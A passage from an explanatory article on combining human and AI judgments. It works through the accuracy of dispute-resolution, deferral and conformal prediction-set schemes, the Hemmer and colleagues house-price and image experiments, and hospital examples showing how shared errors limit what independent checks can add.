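For yes-or-no questions and independent errors, its accuracy is:

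accuracy = h × a + [h × (1 − a) + a × (1 − h)] × t

where h, a and t are the accuracies of the first person, the AI and the second person. If both people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the result is 91.2%. A majority vote of three such people would be right 89.6% of the time. On average the new method needs 1.29 human answers per case, because the second person sees only the 29% of cases in dispute. The vote needs 2.32, even if the third person answers only when the first two disagree.

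The researchers tested the method on existing answers about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether people would be arrested again. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human answers. Beating the AI alone is harder, and their analysis shows that the method does so best when people and the AI are about equally accurate and their errors overlap little. A second person who tends to make the same mistakes as the first will often settle the dispute the wrong way.

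### AI that passes cases to a person

In a system with deferral, the AI answers some cases and passes the rest to a person. The person sees no AI answer for her cases, so none can influence her, and she saves time on the cases the AI answers.

Suppose a hospital's AI would get 85 of 100 cases right if it answered them all. Instead, it answers 70, getting 67 right, and hands a person the 30 it is less confident about. It would have got 18 of those right. If the person gets 22 right, the total is 89. If she gets 16 right, the total is 83, and the hospital would have done better to let the AI answer everything. Handing over the cases where the AI has low confidence therefore helps only if the person is more accurate than the AI on those cases. She may not be, because a blurred image, for example, may be hard for both.

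A good deferral rule must therefore predict the person's errors as well as the AI's. According to Campagner and colleagues, Madras and colleagues first analysed deferral in work with people, and later researchers studied systems trained to complement a person. Most of this work is theoretical, and one of its results is that finding the best arrangement is in general computationally infeasible. A system can still use a rule that is good enough, but the confidence-based routing rules that Xu, Shi and colleagues tested performed little or no better than the better judge alone.

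Deferral also means that nobody checks the cases the AI keeps. In the example, 3 of those 70 answers are wrong and stay uncorrected. The MASAI screening trial avoided this by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### AI that narrows the options

An AI can also leave part of the decision to a person by giving them a short list of possible answers. A prediction set is such a list, built to contain the correct answer in a chosen share of cases. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction.

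Suppose an AI gives a probability to each of 20 possible diseases. A hospital takes 1,000 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and records the probability that the AI gave to each patient's correct disease. If that probability was at least 4% for 950 of the patients, the hospital sets the cut-off at 4%. For each new patient, it lists every disease to which the AI gives a probability of at least 4%. About 95% of the lists should contain the correct disease, if the new patients resemble the old ones. The list may have one entry for an easy case and eight for a difficult one.

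The 95% is only an average. The lists could include the correct disease for 99% of patients with common conditions and for far fewer of those with rare ones. The person also still has to choose. If she can't go outside the list, her accuracy is:

accuracy = P(correct answer is on the list) × P(she picks it, if it is there)

If the AI's first choice is right 85% of the time and 95% of the lists contain the correct answer, she has to pick that answer from at least 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%, of the lists that contain it to match the AI. This is easy when a list has one entry and hard when it has eight. In the experiments that showed people a model's top answers, people often picked a wrong one, which is discouraging, but those lists were not built to a chosen level of coverage.

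Prediction sets add little to yes-or-no questions. The set can contain one answer, which amounts to ordinary advice, or both, which leaves the question to the person. Prediction sets are more promising for a diagnosis with many possibilities, where ruling out most of them saves time. Campagner and colleagues cite research by Straitouri and colleagues on using conformal prediction to achieve complementarity.

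### Dividing the work by source of error

A person and an AI may give different answers because they have different information or because they process the same information differently. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in two experiments. In each, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. Everyone saw each house's address, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms, which the AI also used. Some also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have. The table gives the average error.

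| | No photograph | Photograph for the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with the photograph were still less accurate than the AI, but together with the AI they reduced its error by about $15,000, or 9%. Without the photograph, the reduction was only $3,000 and could have been due to chance. The photograph helped because it showed relevant information that the AI's data lacked, such as the condition of the house. More of the same data would probably not have helped as much.

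In the second experiment, 144 people classified distorted images with one of two AI systems. The researchers had trained one system in the ordinary way and the other partly on people's answers, so that the second would learn to classify the images people found difficult. Working alone, each system got 26.7% of these images wrong, and people got about 30% wrong. People with the ordinary system got 24.7% wrong, and people with the specially trained one got 14.6% wrong.

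The researchers measured that large gain on 15 images, chosen so that the specially trained system and the ordinary one were equally accurate, to isolate the effect of making different errors. On the full set of test images, the specially trained system was worse, with 33.8% wrong compared with 26.7% for the ordinary one. A hospital that used such a system would have to accept the additional errors and rely on its staff to catch them.

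For questions about the past, these results suggest giving a person and an AI different jobs. The person supplies what only someone who was there could know, and writes it down early, before time, other people or an AI can change the memory. The AI searches the records and compares them with the person's account. If the two conflict, somebody checks an independent source.

In the penicillin case, the doctor would write down during the visit what the patient told her about the rash. Eight months later, the AI would compare her note with old letters, prescriptions and test results, and show her the passages that disagree. If the note reports a penicillin allergy and a later letter rules it out, she could ask the allergy clinic for the original result or have the patient tested again.

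The source has to be independent of both accounts. A pharmacy record copied from the same medical file doesn't help, and neither does a second AI that reads only that file. The patient may know more than either, but his memory can also be wrong. Hemmer and colleagues tested the value of giving people information the AI lacks, but their experiments did not include early witness notes or an independent check.

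### One hundred disputed and undisputed cases

To see how much such a check could add, suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about patients. The person gets 20 wrong and the AI gets 15 wrong. They accept every answer they agree on and send each disagreement to a check that is right 90% of the time.

| | 3 shared errors | 10 shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 68 | 75 |
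| Only the person right | 12 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |
| Disputed cases | 29 | 15 |
| Right after the check | 94.1 | 88.5 |

With 3 shared errors, the check settles an average of 26.1 of the 29 disputes correctly. Adding the 68 answers that both got right gives a total of 94.1. With 10 shared errors, the total falls to 75 + 0.9 × 15 = 88.5, although the person and the AI are as accurate as before. The check applies only to disputes, so it can't correct errors they share. Even a perfect check would reach only 97 with 3 shared errors and 90 with 10.

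We would expect three shared errors if the errors were independent, since 20% of 15 is 3. Ten shared errors would be more likely if the person had read the AI's answers first, or if both had relied on the same faulty file.

The check is worth having only if the result is better than the AI's 85. If c is the check's accuracy on disputed cases, it breaks even when:

68 + 29c = 85, so c = 17/29, or about 59%

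75 + 15c = 85, so c = 10/15, or about 67%

These break-even points are the shares of disputes in which the AI is right, so a check that settles a smaller share correctly would do worse than always following the AI. Knowing that a check is 90% accurate on ordinary cases may not be enough to tell whether it would do better, because disputed cases are often harder. A second doctor who is right 80% of the time overall might settle only 55% of the disputes correctly, and the total with 3 shared errors would then be about 84.

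The checks also take time. With 3 shared errors, 29 checks produce 9.1 more right answers than the AI gets alone, or about one for every three checks. With 10 shared errors, 15 checks produce 3.5 more, or about one for every four. If each check takes five minutes, each extra right answer takes about 16 minutes of checking in the first case and 21 in the second. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a design needing long deliberation or constant monitoring may just shift the burden onto its users.

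A hospital that only counted disagreements could easily mistake the worse arrangement for the better one, because the person and the AI agree on 85 cases when they share 10 errors and on only 71 when they share 3. To find out how many errors they share, the hospital has to check a random sample of the cases on which they agree. In a sample of 20, we would expect about 2.4 errors in the worse arrangement and 0.8 in the better one. The hospital would need a larger sample, collected over many weeks, to tell the two apart reliably.

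Sometimes the doctor must act before anyone can settle a dispute. Campagner and colleagues describe two simple rules for such cases: report a condition only if both judges find it, or report it if either does. The first rule produces fewer false alarms, and the second misses fewer real cases. For a penicillin allergy, the second is usually safer if another suitable antibiotic is available. Because some patients will then avoid penicillin unnecessarily, the doctor should still arrange the check and correct the file when the result arrives.
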